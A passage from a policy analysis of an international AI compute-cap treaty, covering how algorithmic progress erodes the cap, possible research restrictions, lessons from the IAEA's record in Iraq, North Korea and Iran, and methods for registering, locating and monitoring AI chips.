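Suppose D is 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the compute used in the largest runs of 2025, and that the treaty takes two years to enter into force and has its first review a year later. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the cap should be 10²⁴ FLOP. If it improves threefold a year, a cap of 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be low enough. MIRI did not derive its cap this way, but the formula shows what a government would have to believe to accept that cap. Anyone who thinks D is 10²⁹ FLOP could accept a cap a hundred times higher.

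### How fast a fixed limit wears away

Estimates of r vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The best-known study examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports its finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three, with a margin of error from about 1.8 to 6.4. The study covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

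Estimates that include later training are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a factor of about 1.6 a year when data and model size are fixed.

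The table shows how much compute a developer would need with today's methods to match a future run at the 10²⁴ cap.

| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Years until it matches a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 13 |
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.7 |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ | 2.7 |

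A permitted run would match the largest models of 2025 in under three years at Ho's best guess, and in eighteen months at the top of MIRI's range.

The five-year figures are the least reliable. Ho points out that most of these estimates rest on few models, often with unknown training compute, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions changes the result by nearly a factor of ten. Still, there is simpler evidence that progress is fast. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests an improvement of two to five times a year.

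A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations that help more as training runs grow. One is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In small experiments described by Ho, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress depends on scale in this way, it would slow once training runs stopped growing, and the 1.6 row would be closer to the truth than the 10 row.

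If the cap slowed research, the case for a narrow treaty would be considerably stronger, but the evidence that it would is thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10²³, so a treaty that relied on this effect would depend on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Ho also observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

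### What a cap on training can miss

Reinforcement learning is now a large part of training. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to high scores. This produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks they were as large an improvement as the transformer. The study of 231 models credited the transformer with cutting the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. Combined with three years of pre-training progress at the threefold annual rate, one gain of that size would make a 10²⁴ FLOP run match a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of that period. The tenfold estimate already includes such gains.

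MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning towards its compute limits, so developers could not avoid them by moving compute from one stage of training to another. Developers could still train more capable models with the same amount of compute by using it more efficiently. Drafters need to state that the limits include compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, because this step closely resembles ordinary use of the model.

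Extra compute at the time of use is harder to control with a training cap, because an operator can let a model reason for longer, or have it make several attempts and choose the best, without any training. Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Barnett points out that if dangerous results require a lot of compute, only large clusters could produce them, and those would already be monitored. That is reassuring only if the monitors check how operators use their models as well as whether they are training new ones.

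Existing models can also help developers train better ones below the cap. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. If a treaty leaves models trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in use, developers will have very capable teachers. MIRI's approved list covers methods of generating training data, so it could exclude distillation. But the list applies only to training runs above 10²² FLOP, and it doesn't cover better prompts or other changes that leave a model's weights unchanged.

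### Lowering the cap or restricting research

To keep the cap equally strict as methods improve, the parties would have to lower it. At the threefold rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² after three years and 4 × 10²¹ after five. The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink too, from sixteen H100s to five after one year and to less than one after three. Sixteen H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory has, and one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Between three and a half and five years after the start, a single home computer could do as much in two years as sixteen H100s can today. A treaty that still regulated only compute would therefore apply to laboratories and eventually to households.

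The alternative is to slow the improvement in methods. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research states must monitor and which they must prohibit. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations.

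Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they argue that steady progress in methods would eventually force governments to monitor home computers, which they consider wrong even if it could work. A sudden advance on the scale of the transformer could weaken the cap with little warning, and a different approach to AI might need so few chips that no compute limit would matter. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, thinks some research restrictions are probably necessary if governments want to hold AI back for more than a few months.

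Restrictions on research have precedents, though none is close. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even when private citizens produce it, and the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. But governments did most nuclear research, and the biologists gave up only a small part of their field. AI methods are already public, and the attempt to restrict the RSA algorithm failed in similar circumstances. Safety researchers also use many of the same methods, so broad restrictions could slow the work that would make it safe to end the treaty.

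The number of people to watch may be small enough to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A government would find it hard to assemble a large secret team without someone noticing the missing researchers. A small group with ordinary hardware would be much harder to find. States that refuse to open their military sites would probably also refuse to open classified research programmes.

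AI systems that do research themselves would undermine any scheme based on watching people. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not clearly able to advance AI research much, which is partly why their draft lets people keep using them. That judgement is becoming outdated. On OpenAI's Codex software project, the share of working days on which contributors completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026, and Epoch AI interprets this as a sign that AI is helping them. A treaty drafted now might also have to restrict some uses of existing models, which would widen its scope again.

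Research restrictions can be useful even if some research evades them. In the table above, slowing progress from tenfold to threefold a year roughly doubles the time before a permitted run matches the largest models of 2025, from 2.7 to 5.7 years. Slowing it to 1.6 times a year extends the time to thirteen years. Ending open publication and stopping the research programmes of large companies might achieve part of this slowdown even if some small projects went undetected. No government has tried this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

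### A cap that only buys time

Governments could also accept that a narrow cap will weaken as methods improve. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the largest models gain the equivalent of a fifteenfold increase in compute each year. With a cap, they gain only the threefold increase from better methods. Over three years, that is a 27-fold increase instead of a roughly 3,400-fold one, and it starts from a much lower level. Under this approach, no one would have to monitor scientists or decide which papers are dangerous.

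MIRI says its agreement "buys the world breathing room" to strengthen international coordination, protect critical infrastructure and work out how to build advanced AI safely. A few years would help a great deal, but only if governments used them for this work rather than treating the problem as solved. Developers would also keep improving their methods while the cap was in force. If efficiency tripled each year and the cap lapsed after five years, the first large run afterwards would benefit from a 243-fold gain, and abilities that might otherwise have appeared gradually could arrive all at once. Developers would accumulate hardware too, unless the treaty also limited chip production. MIRI's draft lets the council limit yearly production, mainly so that a country leaving the agreement could not race ahead quickly.

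A drafter who wants to keep the treaty narrow could write it as an interim agreement, as the superpowers did with SALT I. Its term should be no longer than the cap is likely to remain effective. If governments will tolerate models no more capable than the largest of 2025, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would remain effective for under six years at the threefold rate and under three at the tenfold rate. The parties would need to start negotiating a successor treaty almost as soon as they had signed.

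## Building an inspection body: what the International Atomic Energy Agency offers as a model

An inspection body would have to check whatever cap governments choose, and it would have to be working before better training methods make the cap too weak. Röhrlich recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" vary. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage identifies two essential features: access to the largest data centres and the chip supply chain, and a reputation for establishing facts without taking sides.

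### A bargain over nuclear technology

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and it opened in Vienna in 1957. Its founders offered countries help with reactors, medical isotopes and training if they promised not to use that help for military purposes and let inspectors check. Röhrlich points out that the offer also served American interests. It made nuclear technology look legitimate despite its risks, drew public attention away from weapons and gave the United States a leading role in shaping the new order.

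The agency began modestly. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) repeats a legend that staff at its first home, a Vienna hotel, reached the safeguards department through the laundry room. At first, inspectors could check only particular items, such as a reactor that another country had supplied. A government could build a second reactor with its own resources and keep inspectors out.

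The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, closed most of that gap. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to put all their peaceful nuclear material under inspection. In exchange, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries it accepts as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

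The five recognized nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept inspections. They have volunteered some civilian sites, and the agency chooses which of them to visit. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the agency's conclusion for the five, which covers only "selected facilities" and allows for material that the governments have since withdrawn. This is a serious gap in the precedent for an AI treaty. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI chips, and a treaty that copied the nuclear system would require inspections in almost every country except those two. The use of American and Chinese inspectors in Scher and colleagues' draft is closer to the INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other.

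### From declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards are the agency's system of declarations, accounting and inspections. They are meant to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of that isotope).

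The process starts when a national authority collects figures from the companies and laboratories that hold nuclear material and sends the agency a declaration of what each site has. It also supplies the design of each plant, starting when the government decides to build it. Inspectors can then check that the plant has no hidden pipes or extra rooms before anyone brings in nuclear material.

Next comes accounting, which works like a bank statement:

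material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The difference between a plant's recorded and measured material should be exactly zero for sealed fuel rods. For powders and liquids it rarely is, because every measurement has some error. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also visit to count and sample the material, and they leave seals and cameras in place between visits so that nobody can move it unnoticed. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge".

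How often they visit depends on how quickly a government could turn the material into bomb parts.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Traditional goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 3–12 months | One year |

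In the first row, the goal is longer than the time a violator needs, so inspectors could meet their schedule and still arrive too late. Critics also dispute the quantities. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites a proposal to cut them about eightfold, to around 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. Experts still disagree about how much material is dangerous after decades of experience with bombs, so negotiators of a compute cap should not expect science alone to settle the right threshold.

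Since the 1990s the agency has also evaluated each country as a whole. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts compare the government's declarations with inspectors' findings and outside sources such as news reports and trade data. They also map the routes by which the country could obtain bomb material. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025) explains that they estimate how long each route would take and watch the shorter ones more closely, especially those of two years or less that involve sensitive material. If they find no sign of diversion or hidden activity, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It has done so for 75 countries, according to an EU statement, and is still evaluating 63 others that have accepted its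 fullest inspections.

If something looks wrong, the matter goes to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find a country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. As Wasil (2024) stresses in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, the agency cannot punish anyone itself.

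The IAEA's inspections cost surprisingly little. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) gives a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for verification. The verification budget would buy five or six thousand H100s at their release price. The agency has roughly 2,500 staff, a few hundred of them inspectors, and by its own count it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Its budget is still tight. Member states froze it at the 2025 level, and unpaid contributions total €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, according to an EU statement. An AI inspectorate would probably need more people per site, at least at first, but cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

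### What inspectors missed in Iraq and found in North Korea

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors regularly checked whether its declarations of nuclear material were correct, but they had few ways to check whether the declarations were complete. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret weapons programme, partly near the research sites they had been visiting. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, dates wide recognition of the system's limits to this discovery.

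The agency began work on a remedy in 1993, and in 1997 its Board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it declares far more, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle and factories that make nuclear equipment. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium. In June 2025, the IAEA's director general told the Board that inspectors had used this method to find man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran. But each country must agree to the protocol separately, and 47 of the 191 countries with safeguards agreements had not brought it into force by mid-2025.

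A compute treaty that sent inspectors only to registered data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq, where the IAEA inspected only declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme. The programme was discovered in 1991, but the Model Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access, was not approved until 1997. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is unlikely to remain effective for six years, so inspectors would need the right to look for undeclared clusters from the start.

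North Korea is a different kind of failure, because the agency noticed the deception early but other governments could not agree on a response that stopped it. In 1992 the agency's investigations showed that the North Korean government was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. Inspectors asked to see more, and the government refused. North Korea later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

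### What happened in Iran

In 2002 Iranian dissidents exposed secret nuclear work that inspectors had not found. The agency investigated, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. The sanctions helped produce the 2015 deal, in which Iran limited its enrichment and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The negotiators aimed for a "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb once it decided to, of about a year. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

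By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Israel started bombing the next day, and the United States later joined the war, which lasted twelve days. The finding did not necessarily cause the attack, which must have taken much longer than a day to prepare.

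Inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since, though by that November they had returned to many undamaged ones (IAEA, 2025). Military conflict stopped all fieldwork in February 2026, and on 28 February the United States and Israel launched a new war that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In early June inspectors made one routine visit, to the Bushehr power station (IAEA, 2026). Later that month the parties signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

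Bushehr was again the only Iranian site inspectors visited in the quarter before the Board met in November (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. On 29 November its nuclear chief repeated that inspectors must stay away from attacked facilities until the agency condemns the attacks (Abdul Rahman, 2026, *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*). Grossi calls access a legal obligation. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but they have not verified Iran's for about seventeen months. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where one newly declared enrichment plant is. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began.

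The Board has also moved slowly. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution passed on 10 June by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions, repeats the year-old finding of non-compliance. It still sets no date for the Board to send the Security Council the formal report that the agency's statute requires.

Brundage notes that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions about Iran, yet the country was bombed anyway. He takes this as proof that trusted inspectors are not enough, though he also thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived. Wasil sees the American withdrawal from that deal as a sign of how much such agreements depend on the leaders of powerful countries. Both points suggest that inspection worked while the major powers kept their side of a deal, but that once they stopped, inspectors could only report what was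 being lost.

Iran is also a recent example of Coe and Vaynman's problem, in which openness reassures a rival but also helps it attack. In the autumn the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran wrote to the agency about keeping inspection data confidential. A state that let inspectors into its data centres would have similar worries.

### Which parts carry over to AI chips

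| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Exact for sealed items, approximate for liquids and powders | Exact, chip by chip |
| Sources of supply | Sensitive plants in more than a dozen countries | Mostly one manufacturer, TSMC |
| From permitted to forbidden use | Further processing, over days to months | A change of software |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | Several years |
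| Main owners | Governments and power companies | A few large technology companies |
| Reward for joining | Technology and training | Little for the leading companies |

Accounting is the part of the IAEA model that carries over best. Brundage thinks chips are much easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. That compares companies with countries and leaves out Huawei's separate supply chain. Still, inspectors at a handful of factories could record most new AI chips as they leave. Nuclear inspectors compare one plant's shipping records with the next plant's receipts, and inspectors with a chip register could compare the records of factories, dealers and data centres in the same way. Chips that have already been smuggled would be missing from the register, so its opening count would be wrong.

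The idea of a significant quantity can be translated too. By the conversion rule, the number of H100-equivalents that could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP between two inspections is

missing chips = 10⁹ ÷ seconds between inspections

If inspectors count chips once a year, 32 missing chips are enough for a forbidden run. That number rises to about 390 with monthly counts and about 1,650 with weekly counts, so a treaty can tolerate larger discrepancies when inspectors count more often. These figures hold only if the missing chips end up in one cluster, and they shrink as methods improve.

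Counting chips is much less effective against misuse of chips that never leave their building. Fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor contains 4.5% uranium-235, and Iran would have to enrich it much further to make a bomb, in plants that inspectors know to watch. A data centre needs no such step to switch from answering customers' questions to a forbidden training run, and a large one could finish the run the same day. Periodic visits cannot catch that in time. The agency already receives data remotely from equipment at some reactors, but a compute treaty would depend on continuous monitoring at every large site.

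A missing kilogram of plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, while companies usually write off AI chips after five or six. Old chips can still be a concern for inspectors, however, because better methods increase what they can do. If methods improve threefold each year, sixteen H100s that still work in three years will be able to do what 432 can do today. Replacing chips quickly also creates more paperwork, because inspectors must track them through resale, repair and scrapping. The nuclear system ends safeguards on waste once nobody could practicably recover the material, and a chip register would need equivalent proof that chips had been destroyed.

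Private ownership need not prevent inspection. Many of the reactors that inspectors visit belong to power companies, which report through their governments. AI companies have more valuable secrets to protect than power companies do, though.

The agency's original bargain, help with nuclear technology in exchange for inspections, is the part of the model that is hardest to apply to AI. In the 1950s, countries wanted reactors and needed help to build them. The leading AI companies already have the chips and the expertise, so no agency could offer them much. A similar offer might attract countries with few chips of their own, but it is less important for a cap to bind those countries.

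Some critics say the comparison between nuclear technology and AI fails because only nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Röhrlich answers that most nuclear crises were disputes about where that line lay. Iran, for example, has long insisted that its programme is peaceful, although power stations like Bushehr need far less than 60% enrichment. Governments negotiated the nuclear limits, and they would have to negotiate a compute cap in the same way.

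A harder problem is what Brundage calls the "last mile". Inspectors could see Iran's enrichment far more easily than they could tell whether it had decided to build a weapon. With AI, he expects that following the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models may be quite feasible, but that following the top hundred or thousand would be much harder. Finding out whether a company has switched off a safety feature that slowed its research may be harder still. Nobody knows yet whether breakout would take months, or hours or less. He hopes that trustworthy AI auditors could do some of this checking, though he doesn't claim to know for which risks. A compute cap avoids the part of this problem that concerns intentions.

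### What could start before a treaty

Krawec reviewed 24 of the tools the agency uses to evaluate countries and looked for an AI counterpart to each. She considered how complex each counterpart would be, whether states would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could work. Her paper discusses three in detail.

The agency's database of public information is the easiest part to copy. Software collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for the countries they cover. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's survey of data centres is already a partial example.

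Some governments voluntarily give the agency extra information, for instance about uranium exports, and AI companies could likewise publish summaries of the compute they use. Krawec rates this as only moderately feasible, because companies could stop whenever they like. She gives a low feasibility rating to requiring companies to submit, in confidence, a complete list of the hardware in each data centre, because only a central body with legal powers could demand one.

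These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the pattern makes sense. The tools that could start now depend on information that people publish willingly. This is awkward for treaty drafters because a compute cap needs the hardware list, which has to wait for a treaty. Early work would still be useful, because inspectors could check the first declarations against an existing database and immediately spot missing sites. Krawec credits much of the agency's success to comparing independent sources.

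### The case for a standing inspectorate

The agency is a much better model for a narrow compute treaty than for a broad emergency regime. Its inspectors routinely measure a defined material against a defined quantity, building a record over the years that makes unusual findings easier to spot. Its authority does not expand in a crisis. When war broke out in Iran in 2026, its emergency centre gathered information about possible radiation leaks, a role that grew out of the conventions governments adopted after Chernobyl. The agency could not order either side to do anything, and it had to suspend its own inspections.

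An emergency regime would need records of this kind from before it was triggered. Even in Iran, inspectors at least know how much uranium they are looking for. The precedent therefore supports giving even an emergency regime a permanent inspectorate and leaving the power to issue orders to another body.

Röhrlich finds it too simple to say that Hiroshima led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency opened twelve years after the bombing, several people involved in early nuclear policy doubted that anyone could stop the bomb from spreading, and the founders wanted to promote nuclear technology as well as control it. Her account makes it seem possible to start an AI agency before a disaster makes the danger obvious, which some people argue can't be done. But it also shows how slowly the nuclear agency gained its powers. It could not inspect all of a country's peaceful nuclear material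 until the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it gained short-notice access to undeclared places only forty years after its founding. A compute cap may last three to six years, which is too short for an inspection body to gain its powers that slowly.

Compliance rises and falls with politics, so Wasil would not expect an AI agreement to last forever. It would need to last only until researchers learn how to build advanced systems safely, which he imagines could take 10, 30 or 50 years. A fixed cap would probably stop being effective long before then, so the inspectors would have to outlast the first limit they enforced. A treaty could make the inspectorate permanent and let only the cap expire.

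## Checking a compute limit

An inspector checking a compute cap has to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, confirm that all of them stay where their owners declared them, and determine what they are used for. Registers, sales records and site visits can handle much of the first three tasks. The last is harder because permitted and forbidden AI work use the same basic arithmetic. The cap determines how thorough each step has to be.

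### How the cap sets the size of the search

Suppose a government tries to hide a training run that lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. By the conversion rule, the number of H100s it needs is

chips = cap ÷ (10¹⁵ × 7.8 million)

| Cap | Chips for a hidden 90-day run | Cost of chips | Power needed | Main ways to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | $4 million | 0.3 megawatts | Sales records, informants, site inspections |
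| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | $40 million | 3 megawatts | The same, with some help from satellites |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 | $400 million | 26 megawatts | The same, plus satellites and electricity data |

The last column follows Scher and colleagues, who rated how useful each detection method is for finding clusters of different sizes. They rate satellites and electricity monitoring as very useful to foreign inspectors looking for 10,000 chips, but of no use for finding 100. A state could therefore do much of the searching from outside its rival's territory if the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, but a cap of 10²⁴ would require it to examine purchases, question people and enter ordinary-looking buildings.

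### Finding the chips that already exist

No one keeps a central count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that about two million H100-equivalents were in China at the end of 2025 and that China had received about a tenth of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of very roughly 20 million. A register that covered 99.9% of them would still miss about 20,000, enough for one hidden run to 10²⁶ FLOP or about 150 runs to 10²⁴.

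A high compute cap makes hidden training runs easier, though still difficult, to find. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s have been smuggled into China, enough for fifty hidden runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

Scher and colleagues would require each country to submit a register of all chips in clusters above sixteen H100-equivalents within 120 days, and to update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. Investigators would compare these declarations with the records of chip makers, server makers and distributors, since even a secret government project has probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point. They would also interview data centre technicians and inspect sites that use suspicious amounts of power, such as aluminium smelters that might have been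 converted into data centres. Governments could buy unwanted chips, including broken ones that could be repaired.

Sales records reveal a company's customers and a government's purchases. Foreign inspectors could limit this exposure by checking only a sample of the records, but a sample could easily miss an order for 130 chips.

Under the draft's timetable, authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest could take two years. A cluster of 100 H100s needs 117 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would find it shortly before it could finish a run begun on the first day. But a cluster of 99 that stayed hidden for the full two years could finish six such runs.

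In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to contain AI chips, and satellite images probably cannot show which ones do. Scher and Thiergart think a state that had the chips could hide a site with 5,000 of them.

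### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track, because fewer than twenty facilities fabricate the most advanced ones. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would monitor the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, then packaging, testing and assembly. AI chips contain so much of this memory that inspectors could easily tell them from phone chips. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chip, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

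Factory monitoring shows how many chips have entered circulation since the monitoring began. It also exposes a manufacturer's output and customers, but not what those customers do with the chips.

Huawei's separate supply chain is the hardest to cover. Records from Nvidia and its suppliers would not include Huawei's chips, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. Experts disagree about how quickly this supply chain is catching up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one assessment that China is generations behind in areas such as advanced lithography, and another that its newest chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. It estimates that chip production could become too dispersed to control by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones.

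### Confirming where the chips are

The simplest check is a site visit, in which inspectors compare the chips' serial numbers with the register, count a random sample and install cameras that show whether anyone adds or removes chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within twelve hours. These visits let foreign officials see a site's layout and security.

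Location checks over the internet would reveal less. A server sends a coded challenge to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

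This method locates a chip by its key, so anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect their keys from a capable government. A chip that stops replying may be broken, unplugged or in a secret data centre, so someone still has to check in person.

The United States may soon require some checks of this kind. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make exporters fit advanced chips with a way to show whether they have been diverted to a forbidden destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections of facilities, statements by companies and location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially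 infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could track the chips.

The options differ greatly in strength, and the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that this version calls for "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors learned the same lesson in Iraq. The committee's version also gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

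Congress was considering the bill's language in December 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) links the new restrictions to a US investigation into alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department had already issued a rule in November to close a loophole in its chip controls. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

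These measures would give treaty inspectors useful technology and records, but the committee's version covers only chips exported from the United States or moved within or between foreign countries. Most of the world's AI compute is inside the United States, and China would want to check that compute too.

### Establishing what the chips are doing

Inspectors could read the code that a data centre runs. This needs no new technology and gives strong evidence, provided the operator shows them the real code. But it exposes the design of the operator's models and perhaps their weights, which a government may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

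Sensors outside the chips reveal much less. Training and ordinary use tend to produce different patterns of power consumption and network traffic. In cooperative tests, software has identified AI training from such patterns with 95% accuracy. If it erred equally often on training and other work, it would wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 honest clusters. Nobody has tested it systematically against operators who try to fool it, and Scher and Thiergart expect an operator willing to train more slowly could often succeed. They propose letting inspectors read the code for permitted work once, while recording the sensor readings it produces. Inspectors would need to see the code again only if the readings changed.

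Another method makes large training runs impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a "pod" of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors can check the cables and watch them by camera without seeing any code.

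Restricting communication between pods of chips works much better with a high compute cap. A pod of 128 H100s working alone would need 25 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about 90 days to reach 10²⁴. To enforce the lower cap, inspectors would have to shrink the pods to around sixteen chips, though running a large model efficiently can take dozens or even a few hundred.

Better methods for training across many sites would weaken these limits, wherever the cap is set. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether such methods can scale to the most advanced models. If the methods improve, inspectors will have to monitor smaller sites and check whether sites are working together.

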